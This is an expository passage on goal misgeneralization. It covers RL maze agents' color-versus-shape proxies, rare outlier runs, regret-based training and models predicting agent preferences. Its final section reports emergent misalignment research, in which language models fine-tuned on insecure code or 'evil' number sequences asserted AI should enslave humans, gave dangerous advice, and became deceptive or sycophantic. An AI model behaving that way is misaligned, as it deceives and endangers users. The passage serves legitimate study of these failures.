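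In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is a share of test mazes, not of training runs. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior was consistent across several seeds, but several seeds are too few to rule out different behavior in 5% or 10% of runs. The images also contained little information about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the largest mazes, any object still visible after the image was shrunk was only one to four pixels in size.

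### A thousand agents in a small maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze. It was always five squares by five and had no dead ends, so an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. The objects had pure colors, and their shapes were visible at the agent's resolution. Training took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and the researchers trained over 1,000 agents.

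Within each batch, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the mazes used in training. The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which of two objects it reached first and how many steps it took. They used the step count to distinguish an agent with an unintended goal from one that had lost its skill. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average and a random one about 96.

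An agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To find out how often, the researchers made one object invisible, and agents still stepped on it first about 20% of the time. An agent that always heads for the gem would thus reach it first in about 80% of mazes, so 80% counts as full preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share q of mazes and for the line in the rest, the share in which it reaches the gem first should be

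0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A measured 65% therefore means the agent heads for the gem about 75% of the time. A share well above 80% suggests the agent is avoiding the other object.

| Object in training | Background | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Most agents prefer a yellow gem to a red line, but many prefer a green line to the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line, many without a strong preference |
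| Red line | Black | 100 | Agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem |
| Yellow line or red line | Gray | 100 each | Red and green lines now fare alike against the gem, but more agents lose their skill |
| White line | Black | 512 | A few agents behave unlike all or nearly all the others |

The first batch reproduced the original result. Most of the 100 agents remained skilled and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Both lines match the training object in shape and differ from it in color, so a general preference for color over shape doesn't explain why agents chose the green line so much more often than the red one.

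Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores images. Each pixel has one number for each of the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red channel alone, the green channel alone, or both, and each works equally well in training. On a black background, the channels the agent uses determine which test objects it can see.

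| Channel the agent uses | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem | Red line and green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible | Only the red line visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible | Only the green line visible |

An agent that uses the green channel should go to the gem when the other object is a red line, which it can't detect. To someone who thinks in terms of color and shape, this looks like a preference for yellow. The table holds only roughly on textured backgrounds, because a missing color can show up as a dark patch. Some colors are also more common in the textures than others, which the researchers believe is why the red and green lines gave such different results in the first batch.

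They tested the explanation with the agents trained on black backgrounds. If it is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences had a correlation of about 0.75 (R² = 0.56), so the first accounts for 56% of the variance in the second. However, both tests include the red line, so anything that made an agent pass over red lines would raise the correlation, even if it had nothing to do with how the agent had learned to find its goal.

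### Color in most runs, the channel by chance

These results suggest a way to combine simplicity bias and underspecification, with each explaining a different part of the agents' behavior. Perhaps nearly all the agents find the goal by its color because color is easier to learn than shape. The red and green channels are about equally easy to learn, so the seed would then determine which one an agent uses, and the choice would vary widely across runs.

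The effect of the backgrounds fits this reading well. If textures make one channel easier to use than the other, most runs should settle on the easier channel, and runs on a plain background should be more evenly divided, which is roughly what happened. The image networks of Scimeca and colleagues also favored color, the cue that took the fewest parameters to learn. But nobody has measured the difficulty of color, shape or the separate channels in the maze, so "about equally easy" is inferred from the even split that it is supposed to explain.

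Many agents fit less well because they had no strong preference between the red and green lines, which suggests that they used both channels. If so, the seed sets how much weight an agent gives each channel rather than picking one, as it may have set how much each BERT model relied on word overlap.

Color also can't explain why many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem. Both objects are visible in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel and ignored shape should go to whichever object is closer and choose each about half the time. A clear preference for the line means that shape, or something else that distinguishes the objects, matters too. The agents with no preference between the red line and the gem are easier to explain, since an agent that used only the red channel and ignored shape would behave this way.

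Measurement error can't account for much of the 44% of variance that the regression leaves unexplained, because with 1,000 mazes, chance shifts an agent's measured preference by less than two percentage points. A straight line may be the wrong curve for preferences that mostly lie between 20% and 80%. One agent, Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had relied on the green channel, it should have chosen the yellow gem over the red line. The researchers suggest that it learned to prefer the line shape and, less strongly, the color green.

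The batch trained on a red line is the hardest to reconcile with the layered reading. Pure red on black appears in only one channel, so the seed could not affect which channel an agent relied on, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally visible in the red channel, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. This split fits neither a preference for shape, which would have led all the agents to the line, nor a response to red alone, which would have left each agent indifferent.

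The researchers say they can't explain this. One possible explanation comes from another test of the same batch, in which agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have taken the green and blue lines for walls. Yellow contains green, so some agents may also have avoided the yellow line. If so, the seed would determine how an agent reacts to a color it never had to use in training, which is separate from how it finds its goal.

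The evidence therefore supports the first layer better than the second. Color strongly affects most agents' choices, but the seed determines more than which color channel an agent relies on, and some agents also use shape. A developer who knew only the pipeline could predict that an agent trained on textured backgrounds would probably choose the gem over the red line. To predict what the agent would do with a green line, the developer would have to test that agent, because agents that differed only in their seed made different choices.

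### Behaviors that appear in one run in 500

To look for rare behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three color channels, which gives the agents more ways to find it. The researchers tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, which produced 22 numbers per agent, and searched these results for outliers with several detection tools.

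The agents had all learned to reach the white line, but they behaved differently when tested with other objects. Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Agent-2875 strongly favored purple lines and did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-2505 had no color preference and was skilled in every test. Two others seemed to ignore the blue channel.

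Suppose a behavior appears in 1 run in 500. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (499/500)ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behavior at least once |
|---|---|
| 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 512 | 64% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

Most of the retraining studies described so far used 100 runs or fewer and would probably have missed a behavior this rare. Even a batch of 512 runs would miss more than a third of such behaviors. On one graphics processor, 1,500 runs take about 1,000 hours in the small maze and would take 60,000 hours in the original maze.

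The frequency is very uncertain because each "1 in 512" is based on a single agent. The 95% confidence interval for one case in 512 runs is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also looked for outliers after seeing the data, and in any group of 512 some agent will be the most extreme on each measure. Each agent's preferences are real, since they were measured over 1,000 mazes, but another batch of 512 might contain no agent like Agent-439. If the true frequency is 1 in 512, that would happen 37% of the time.

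The researchers list ten outliers in this batch but regard one as almost certainly a statistical artifact. The other nine make up 1.8% of the batch. At that rate, 25 runs would have a 36% chance of including at least one. A developer would need far more runs to rule out a particular rare goal than to learn whether rare goals occur, because each kind of outlier is rarer than outliers as a group.

Neither explanation of proxies predicts these outlier agents in any detail, but both allow for them. Even a strong simplicity bias allows for exceptions, because in the volume theory very complicated functions still arise in a small share of runs. Underspecification allows for any agent that solves the training task. Knowing the preference that 99% of runs share is therefore enough to make a good guess about the next model, but not to rule out a dangerous exception.

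### How rare contrary levels can be before the proxy wins

In the experiments so far, the training levels have mostly given no reason to prefer the intended goal to the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a few levels do. They define a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behavior is similar to the intended goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones.

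Their formal definition classifies levels by whether a policy can be optimal for the proxy but fall short on the true goal. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π) is its expected reward under the true goal in a given level, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a V(π) more than C below the best possible. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing, while one with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because an agent can take the shortest path to the corner without touching the cheese.

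Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with rewards between 0 and 1. Training never finds a perfectly optimal policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it ends with a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training could return a policy that is optimal for the proxy but falls more than βC short of the best possible reward in deployment.

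A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 1% and ε = 2%, it counts as good enough. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.5, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

This theorem extends D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification to training data that contain some evidence against the proxy. If that evidence is rare enough, the proxy is still one of the solutions that perform nearly equally well. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the proxy, and the researchers state that they are describing a possibility and not modeling inductive bias.

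The researchers trained agents on three small games in the standard way, with levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training learned the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
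| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents did well on the usual levels and followed the proxy on the distinguishing ones. The 2% of randomly placed coins that Langosco and colleagues found so effective is therefore not a general rule. Training needed about ten times as much contrary data to overcome the corner proxy as the dish proxy. A preference for easy features might produce this difference, since a fixed corner could be easier to learn than a moving object, while a dish and a piece of cheese are probably about equally easy to detect. But the researchers didn't measure ease of learning independently, so the comparison gives only weak support to simplicity bias.

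Marty and colleagues' compression rule implies that a longer run on the same mixture should also help, because the penalty for the proxy's errors keeps growing. In the dish game, training for substantially longer made agents only slightly more robust.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the proxy. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so a loss of 0.5 on 1% of levels lowers the average by only 0.005. Minimax regret training is meant to make the largest regret as small as possible, so the same loss counts as the full 0.5. They prove that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, provided that training can draw on the levels found in deployment and that the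 reward in them is correct.

An automated "adversary" estimates the agent's regret on many levels and trains the agent more often on those where regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese fails on the distinguishing levels, so their share in training rises. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, which was too few for standard training. The most advanced version, which also edited levels and calculated the best achievable reward exactly, performed well in all three games even when the share was 1 in 100,000.

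Designers usually can't calculate the best achievable reward, so the other versions estimated it from the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in that level. This failed in the keys game, where agents rarely did well on the distinguishing levels by chance. The estimate for those levels was too low, so the regret looked small, and the level-editing method did worse than standard training. When no training level was distinguishing, the adversary could help only if its edits could create such levels.

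These results matter for both explanations because the regret-based methods change which levels the agent sees but not which solutions the network can represent. If the agent learns the proxy at 1% under standard training but the true goal under regret-based training, then the network is able to learn the true goal, and its preference for the proxy can be overcome. However, the researchers averaged over seeds, so their thresholds don't show whether all the runs shifted together or a growing share of runs switched to the true goal.

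### Goals that vary within one agent

For the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took one agent from each type of training and tested it in 122 mazes with the same walls and different cheese positions. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the agents gradually went to the cheese instead of the corner in more of the positions. An agent between the two extremes goes to the cheese in some positions and not in others, so there may be no single answer to which of the two goals it has.

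In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where the designer could specify some goals to the agent directly and not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice among them was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues propose implicit goal conditioning as an explanation: subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment, as if it had received an instruction.

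If they are right, a preference averaged over many levels can hide a rule. Suppose an agent reaches the gem first in half the mazes. It might go to the nearer object each time, or it might go to the gem when some detail of the maze is present and to the line when it is absent. In the second case, the agent would always go to the gem in a new set of mazes that all had that detail. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe as having no preference could be of this second kind, and sorting the results by features of the maze could show whether they are.

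An agent's goal can also change during training. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned reward for cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. The best policy was to cut fewer trees when they were scarce. The agent first learned to cut as fast as it could, destroyed the forest, and only later learned to cut sustainably. It learned the simpler goal first, as simplicity bias predicts.

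However, the agent's own progress also explains the order. While it was bad at cutting, trees were plentiful, and cutting as many as possible was right. The two goals differ when trees are scarce, and the agent didn't face a shortage until it was skilled enough to cause one. Rohin Shah and colleagues ran this agent in 256 parallel copies of the environment, not in 256 training runs with different seeds, so the experiment can't show how consistently the simple goal comes first.

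The length of a training episode can have a similar effect. In the videos published with *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents collect apples while monsters chase them, and they can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting many extra shields after all the monsters were gone, while those trained in 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples. Longer episodes leave more time after the last monster is gone, which is the only time the training reward differs between an agent that pursues shields for their own sake and one that uses them for protection.

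## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Many details of a pipeline besides episode length can change an agent's goal. Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it had trained on. They ran each of many pipelines once, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek had varied only the seed within each batch.

### The agents and the tests

Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent's input was a 128-by-128-pixel image of the maze. It received +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The goal was one of 12 possible objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

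The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. The first analysis used these 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. A second analysis added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brings no reward, for a total of 298.

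For the tests, the researchers put two objects in each maze. They added one color (green) and two shapes (circles and hollow diamonds), which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, about 8.2 million episodes altogether.

Training with one rewarded object at a time doesn't require an agent to have consistent preferences among the others. To check whether its preferences are consistent anyway, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other. The odds multiply under this model, so an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. An agent with erratic preferences would fit the model badly, because 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs.

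Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even among objects they had never seen. Because the scores come from the same agent's other choices, this percentage doesn't measure how well training history predicts preferences.

### Which features the agents valued

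The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as "red" or "cross", by averaging its scores for all objects with that feature. Some features were more salient, meaning that agents trained on objects with those features were more likely to pursue other objects that shared them. Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross mattered most. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the walls, was the least salient feature, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

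Preferences learned early tended to persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage.

Established values also inhibited new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This may be because it had less to learn from the second stage. In the training curves, performance often dropped when the goal changed, but it did not drop in some pipelines where the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Gradient starvation has a similar effect within a single stage of training.

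### Simulating the training

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten latent variables, w, and simulates how training would change those variables.

The method describes an object by a list φ of ten features (four colors and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value to the agent is

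v = φ · Sw,

where S is the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries control how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and its other entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another. For example, the fitted S treats circles and diamonds as similar, so training on a diamond raises the value of circles. Reaching neither object has a value of 0. In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted chance of reaching A first is

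e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1).

In a training maze with no distractor, the chance p of reaching the goal is e^v / (e^v + 1). The simulation changes w by gradient ascent (gradient descent in reverse), which increases

p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The term τh(p) rewards some unpredictability, so the simulated agent never becomes perfectly reliable. The steps become zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. For a second stage, the simulation continues from the latents the first stage produced.

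All the steps for one goal point in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so there is a formula for the result:

new w = old w + [(1/τ − old value of the goal) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ.

The settings of w that give the goal its target value 1/τ form a flat surface. The formula projects w onto this surface, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point there. A second stage projects the result onto the surface for the second goal. Gradient descent did the same in the linear model with two weights, where the features' units had the role that S has here.

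The simulation needs S, τ and a starting value for the latents, 57 numbers in total. An outer loop adjusts these numbers until the simulated preferences match the observed ones as closely as possible across all the agents in the fitting data. Every pipeline then uses the same numbers.

### A red cross, then a red plus

Suppose S is diagonal, with entries of 2 for every shape and 1 for every color, the latents start at zero and the target value is 4. The goal is a red cross. For the cross and red latents, Sᵀφ is (2, 1), and its squared length is 5. The goal's value has to rise from 0 to 4, so the latents become 4/5 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8). A cross of another color then has a value of 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, and a red object of another shape has a value of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If a maze contains one of each, the agent picks the cross in 1/(1 + e^(−2.4)), or about 92%, of the episodes in which it reaches either.

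If the same agent is then trained on a red plus, the object already has a value of 0.8 because it is red, so its value has to rise by only 3.2. The latents for plus and red increase by 3.2/5 × (2, 1) = (1.28, 0.64). The table gives the value of each feature after different training histories.

| Training | Cross | Plus | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red plus only | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
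| Red cross, then red plus | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 2.56 | 3.2 | 1.44 |

The agent still values the cross fully after the second stage, because the mazes in that stage contain no crosses, so a preference for them doesn't lower its reward. It comes to value red more, and values plus less than it would have without the earlier training. It would choose a blue cross over a blue plus about 65% of the time, although it trained on the plus last.

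Inhibition is stronger when the goals share a more salient feature. For an agent trained on a blue cross, a red cross already has a value of 3.2, so training on the red cross adds only 0.16 to the value of red, compared with 0.8 for an agent trained only on the red cross.

The order of the stages matters in the table because the two goals share a feature. With a red cross and a blue plus, the calculation gives the same values in either order. Similarly, the real agents showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

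### Comparison with rival models

Brown and Young compared their model with four altered versions and with random guessing. The loss in the table is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted outcomes.

| Model | Loss on held-out pipelines | Loss on two-stage pipelines after fitting only to one-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
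| Also values pairs of features, but has no confusion between features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Has no confusion between features (diagonal S) | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing which goals an agent trained on helps predict its preferences far more than knowing their order. The model that ignores order comes within about 1.5% of the full model's loss on held-out pipelines. The model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, so an agent's most recent goal is not enough to predict its preferences.

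This may partly reflect the choice of pipelines. The two models should not differ on one-stage training. Order also has little effect in 48 of the 96 two-stage pipelines without distractors, because the two goals share no features. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

The transfer to two-stage training is more impressive. A model that has seen only one-stage agents must predict persistence and inhibition from the simulated dynamics alone, yet its loss on two-stage agents is about half that of random guessing. It also beats the model that ignores order by a wider margin here, about 8%. The test is not fully independent, because at least 96 of the two-stage agents are copies of one-stage agents used in the fitting that were then trained further.

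The researchers also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach by assigning each feature a separate value for each agent and adding the values up. Such a model, fitted directly to the agents' choices, has a loss of 0.125. The full model's loss on the same data is 0.151, so it achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over random guessing. Giving each object its own value for each agent lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.092, so some preferences depend on combinations of features.

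### How much the seed could matter

The fitted model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. It makes the same prediction for every seed of a given pipeline. If half the runs of each pipeline preferred one object and half the other, no method that knew only the pipeline could be right much more than half the time. The accuracy therefore suggests that most preferences would recur if someone retrained the agents with new seeds. Overfitting to individual agents can't explain much of the accuracy, because the model has only 57 parameters to fit 298 agents, and its loss is hardly higher on held-out pipelines.

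The average includes many easy cases, though. For an agent trained on a red cross, only 15 of the 276 pairs set a red object of another shape against a cross of another color. These pairs correspond to the choice between the yellow gem and the red line, but a model could get all 15 wrong and still be right about 95% of the time if every pair counted. The average is therefore weak evidence of how consistent such choices are across seeds.

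Accuracy is also lower, at 79.03%, when the researchers count only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Suppose an agent reaches one object in 6 of 100 episodes and the other in 2. Across all episodes, the difference is 4 percentage points, which counts as a near-tie. Leaving out the 92 episodes in which the agent reached neither object turns this into a 75–25 preference. The lower figure therefore includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object.

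Brown and Young acknowledge that they trained each agent with a single seed and argue that the many similar pipelines serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. This argument is reasonable for average effects such as the salience of crosses, which several agents show. It works less well for persistence, because the eight copies of each first-stage agent start from the same network. If the blue-diamond agent happened to develop an unusually strong preference for blue, its descendants could all inherit it, and it would look like an effect of the pipeline. One run per pipeline also can't reveal a behavior that appears in one run in 500.

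### What the saliency matrix leaves unexplained

A single S works across all these pipelines, which is evidence for a consistent inductive bias. Simplicity could be the source of that bias, but the study doesn't test this, since the researchers fit S to the agents' behavior. Saying that agents prefer crosses because crosses are salient only restates the result. S is still useful because it also predicts preferences in pipelines that weren't used to fit it.

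The product SSᵀ gives the relative strength of each feature: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. It's not obvious that a cross is simpler than a diamond. Black probably scores low because the maze walls were black, so repainting them might change its score. Testing simplicity bias would require measuring how hard each feature is to learn, as Marty and colleagues did for colored digits, and predicting S from those measurements.

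*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) starts instead from a measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the weight settings near a given one have almost as little regret. The paper proves that an idealized Bayesian learner trades regret against complexity, as measured by the coefficient, and may favor a simple policy with higher regret until it has seen enough data. Real agents trained in a small gridworld learned in sudden stages, with regret falling as the coefficient rose. Comparing the coefficients of cross-seeking and red-seeking agents could show whether the salient features are also the simpler ones.

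### Why shape mattered more than color

In the earlier maze experiments, most agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. Here agents usually chose by shape instead, which Brown and Young attribute to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, citing two earlier studies. But the earlier maze agents also used convolutional networks, and the ResNet20 that preferred color in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments is a convolutional network too.

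Whether a network favors shape can depend on its training data. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, taught small networks category names that depended only on shape. They then presented a new object with three others, one matching it in shape, one in color and one in texture, and counted the one that produced the most similar activity inside the network as its choice. Before training, a convolutional network chose the shape match 38% of the time and the color match 42%. After training on six examples of each of eight categories, it chose the shape match 75% of the time. Networks taught color-based categories developed a color bias, and needed less data.

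*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found a shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet, where shape is often a good guide to the label. In the maze, by contrast, color and shape predicted the reward equally well, so the reward can't have taught the agents to prefer shape. The strength of the ImageNet bias also varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, which is a reason to repeat the maze experiment with more seeds.

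Several differences between the maze experiments could have contributed to the reversal.

| | Earlier mazes | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | One object, usually a yellow line | 12 objects in black, red and blue |
| Test | Mainly lines against gems | All pairs of 24 objects |
| Size of a maze square | As little as 2–3 pixels a side in the original, about 13 in the simplified version | 16 pixels a side |
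| Background | Textured, black or gray | Plain, with black walls |
| Network | IMPALA | A shallower standard network with three convolutional layers |

Poor visibility in the original maze can't be the whole explanation, because most of the agents Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained still preferred the gem once the shapes were visible.

Whether an agent prefers shape or color also depends on the particular shape and color of its goal. The strengths in SSᵀ average 6.2 for the four shapes used as goals and 3.6 for the three colors, but the average for colors rises to 4.7 without black. With the fitted values, the projection formula predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red plus about 83% of the time. With the same values, it predicts that an agent trained on a red diamond will choose a red plus over a blue diamond about 67% of the time. The experiments included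 no lines or gems, so the model can't predict those agents' preferences.

The background could also determine which cues two objects share. On a black background, a red object and a blue one have no color channel in common. On a white floor, both would appear as dark shapes in the green channel, and an agent that used this channel could tell them apart only by shape. The walls in Brown and Young's maze were black, so the floor must have been some other color. This effect may therefore have led the agents to prefer shape. Retraining the same agents with differently colored floors and walls would test this.

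## How fine-tuned language models generalize from narrow training data

Brown and Young's agents carried preferences from one stage of training into the next, and language models carry over far more. A pretrained model can already imitate doctors, swindlers and fictional robots, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples can change its behavior in ways that have little to do with the subject of those examples.

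Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But when asked a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

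At least two rules fit the training data. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. The broad rule is to be malicious in general, which is the proxy if the developer wanted only flawed code. Both rules produce flawed code on held-out coding requests, so a developer who checked only those could not tell which rule the model had learned.

It isn't obvious which rule is simpler. The broad rule is shorter to state because it doesn't have to be limited to code, but the narrow rule changes fewer of the model's answers.

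Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for the flaws, for example for teaching. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned, so the researchers suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters more than the code itself. "Malicious" describes the broad rule only roughly, because the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did so but showed little misbehavior elsewhere.

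Fine-tuning on number sequences can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and trained other models on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained models gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Similarly, asking models trained on insecure code to answer inside a Python template made all of them more misaligned, including some that had seemed unaffected. A model can therefore misbehave outside the training task, but it does so more often in contexts that resemble that task.

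### Differences between models and between runs

The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and close to zero for weaker ones. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect is clearest in the most recent models. A wider comparison doesn't support this as a general rule. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of misbehavior and left out test items from the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, they measure the shift as

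(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

For example, a rise in deceptive answers from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, because it is half of the possible increase. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
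| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The data and procedure were the same for every model, so the starting model strongly affects how far the misbehavior spreads. Size doesn't explain the differences. The two newest models shifted least. On the eight questions from the original work, the average misalignment rate after training on insecure code was 0.00. Some of the largest shifts may reflect damage to the model, since Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability.

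The result for Qwen3.8-27B may have arisen because the fine-tuning did not change the state-space mechanism that 48 of its 64 layers use. The other 16 layers use full attention, the usual way a language model combines information from different words. Misbehavior can still spread in state-space models, though, as it did in Falcon Mamba in another study described below.

These rates are averages over answers, so they don't show how much training runs differ. A 20% average could come from models that all misbehave in a fifth of their answers, or from one model in five that always misbehaves. Published work gives little information about the spread across runs. Betley and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five seeds and plotted the range, but don't give its value in the text. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats most of its experiments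 with three seeds and reports the mean. Three or five runs would usually miss an outcome that occurs in one run in ten.

Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and they note that their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test items. Suppose the shift in each run varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average over 13 datasets would then have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and the difference between two models' averages would have one of about 0.020. The gap between Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B is 0.023, so new seeds could easily reverse their order, but would be very unlikely to reverse that of Ministral and Qwen3.8.

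### Evidence that training favors the broad rule

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the two rules. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard", used measures of efficiency and stability and found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. These measures fit the theories of which solution training reaches. If "efficient" means needing only a small change in the weights, gradient descent favors the efficient solution in the linear model. If "stable" means surviving small disturbances to the weights, a stable solution occupies a broad region, which training is more likely to find according to the volume argument.

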